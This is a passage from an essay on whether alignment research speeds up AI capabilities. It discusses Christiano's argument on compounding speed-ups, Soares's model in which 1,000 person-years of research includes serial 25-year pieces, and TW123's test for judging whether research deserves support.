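A commenter who works on alignment at DeepMind replied that compounding changes nothing if capabilities grow exponentially. A discovery brings every later advance forward only by the time others would have needed to make the same gain. If capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10 per cent, it saves ln 1.1 / ln 2, or 0.14 years (about 50 days), whether it comes early or late. The absolute gap in capabilities keeps growing, but the time saved stays the same.

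The reply holds for any model in which the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, even if growth is faster than exponential. It fails if a discovery makes investors spend more than they otherwise would at the same level of capability. ChatGPT may have had this effect, because it made existing abilities visible to investors. The case for compounding is therefore much stronger for a popular product than for a slightly better algorithm.

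*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also warns that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed them. Christiano's estimate already allows for this, since it assumes that no safety researcher takes any care.

### Soares's 1,000 person-years

Soares argued in 2022 that research can do net harm even if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He had often heard people defend their work by saying that it produced, for example, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. He objected that some alignment research takes a long time no matter how many people do it.

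In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. With 180 suitable researchers, that part would take five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces of 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but each step within a piece depends on the one before, so each piece takes at least 25 years.

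If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to align it. But if a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work at once and brings AGI forward by two years, researchers will have done only 24 of the 25 years on each of the long pieces when AGI arrives. They will have completed 996 of the 1,000 person-years, and the AGI will not be aligned.

This also shows the flaw in using a simple ratio of safety to capabilities. The divisible work never limited the field, yet the project looks excellent by that measure because it completed nine-tenths of the alignment problem in exchange for two years.

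Soares thinks the study of how current systems behave is easier to divide among researchers. Many people can observe models in parallel, and a large group of them might one day work out what an alien mind is thinking. He thinks theoretical work on minds and optimisation is much harder to divide, because it may depend on someone finding the right concepts. He compares it with general relativity and with Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field also has to wait for a new generation that has learned the old concepts but is young enough to replace them.

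The model's result is different if the side effects are as small as Christiano thinks. A 1 per cent speed-up over 26 years brings AGI forward by about three months, which still leaves more than the 25 years alignment needs. In this example, a speed-up is fatal if it exceeds about 4 per cent and harmless otherwise. Nobody knows the real dates, so each lost month adds some risk. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, and alignment needed 25, bringing AGI forward by two years would lower the chance of success from 50 to about 43 per cent. Bringing it forward by five weeks would lower the chance by about a third of a percentage point.

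Soares and Christiano therefore disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Soares aims his criticism mainly at people who do capabilities work at AI companies and say it helps alignment a little or will make alignment easier later. Christiano was defending safety research with accidental side effects, and he too was sympathetic to the view that people shouldn't build larger models just to study safety problems sooner. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive.

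The model depends heavily on the four 25-year pieces. If alignment mostly requires experiments on real systems, adding researchers would speed it up, and giving up two years for 900 person-years of research would be well worth it. Automated research could also weaken Soares's assumption if AI agents can work through a difficult theory in months. But the agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study made many short attempts at measurable problems, which is the sort of work he already considered divisible.

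A commenter on Soares's post raised the same problem that Ngo saw in the arguments for scaling. Nobody can yet check how much current research will help alignment, so people tend to decide that their own project is good on balance. The same uncertainty applies to theoretical research, which Soares views more favourably but admits might also advance capabilities. He trusts theoretical researchers more to keep a dangerous result to themselves, and expects other machine-learning researchers to pay less attention if they do share it. He also notes that unusual research is less likely to bring AGI forward, but might bring it forward by much more if it does, because nobody else would have had the same idea soon.

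### Whether someone is a good person for doing the work

Altman complained in the 2023 interview that people treat capabilities researchers as bad and alignment researchers as good. He said this sounds reasonable, but that the two kinds of research are "almost the same thing", because progress on each has helped OpenAI with the other. Christiano disagreed in part, arguing that making AI more capable sooner doesn't reduce the danger from systems that are trying to cause harm, since weak systems were never going to kill anyone. Altman also had an obvious interest in denying that the distinction matters.

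The dispute is often about people. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people arguing about alignment and capabilities often really want to know whether a researcher is a good person for doing the work, someone contributing to humanity rather than just an employee of an AI company. TW123 thinks the question of what counts as alignment often seems secondary.

TW123 proposes two other questions. One is whether the research has a real chance of reducing existential risk from AI, after allowing for any harm it does by changing when advanced AI arrives. The other is whether markets, governments, the public and the wish for status already provide enough incentive to do it. Research is worth praising and recommending if it could reduce the risk and the incentives are too weak.

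By this test, the same technique can deserve support in one year and not in another. In 2017 RLHF had a plausible connection to safety and no large market. By 2023 every chatbot developer had a commercial reason to improve RLHF, so donors had much less reason to fund ordinary work on it. GELU fails the test because nobody had any reason to think it would reduce existential risk, though Hendrycks did nothing wrong by inventing it.

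The test works less well for companies. The developers' character makes no difference for an activation function, but someone deciding whether to join Anthropic or invest in it needs to know how its leaders will behave when safety and commercial success conflict, and that depends partly on their character.
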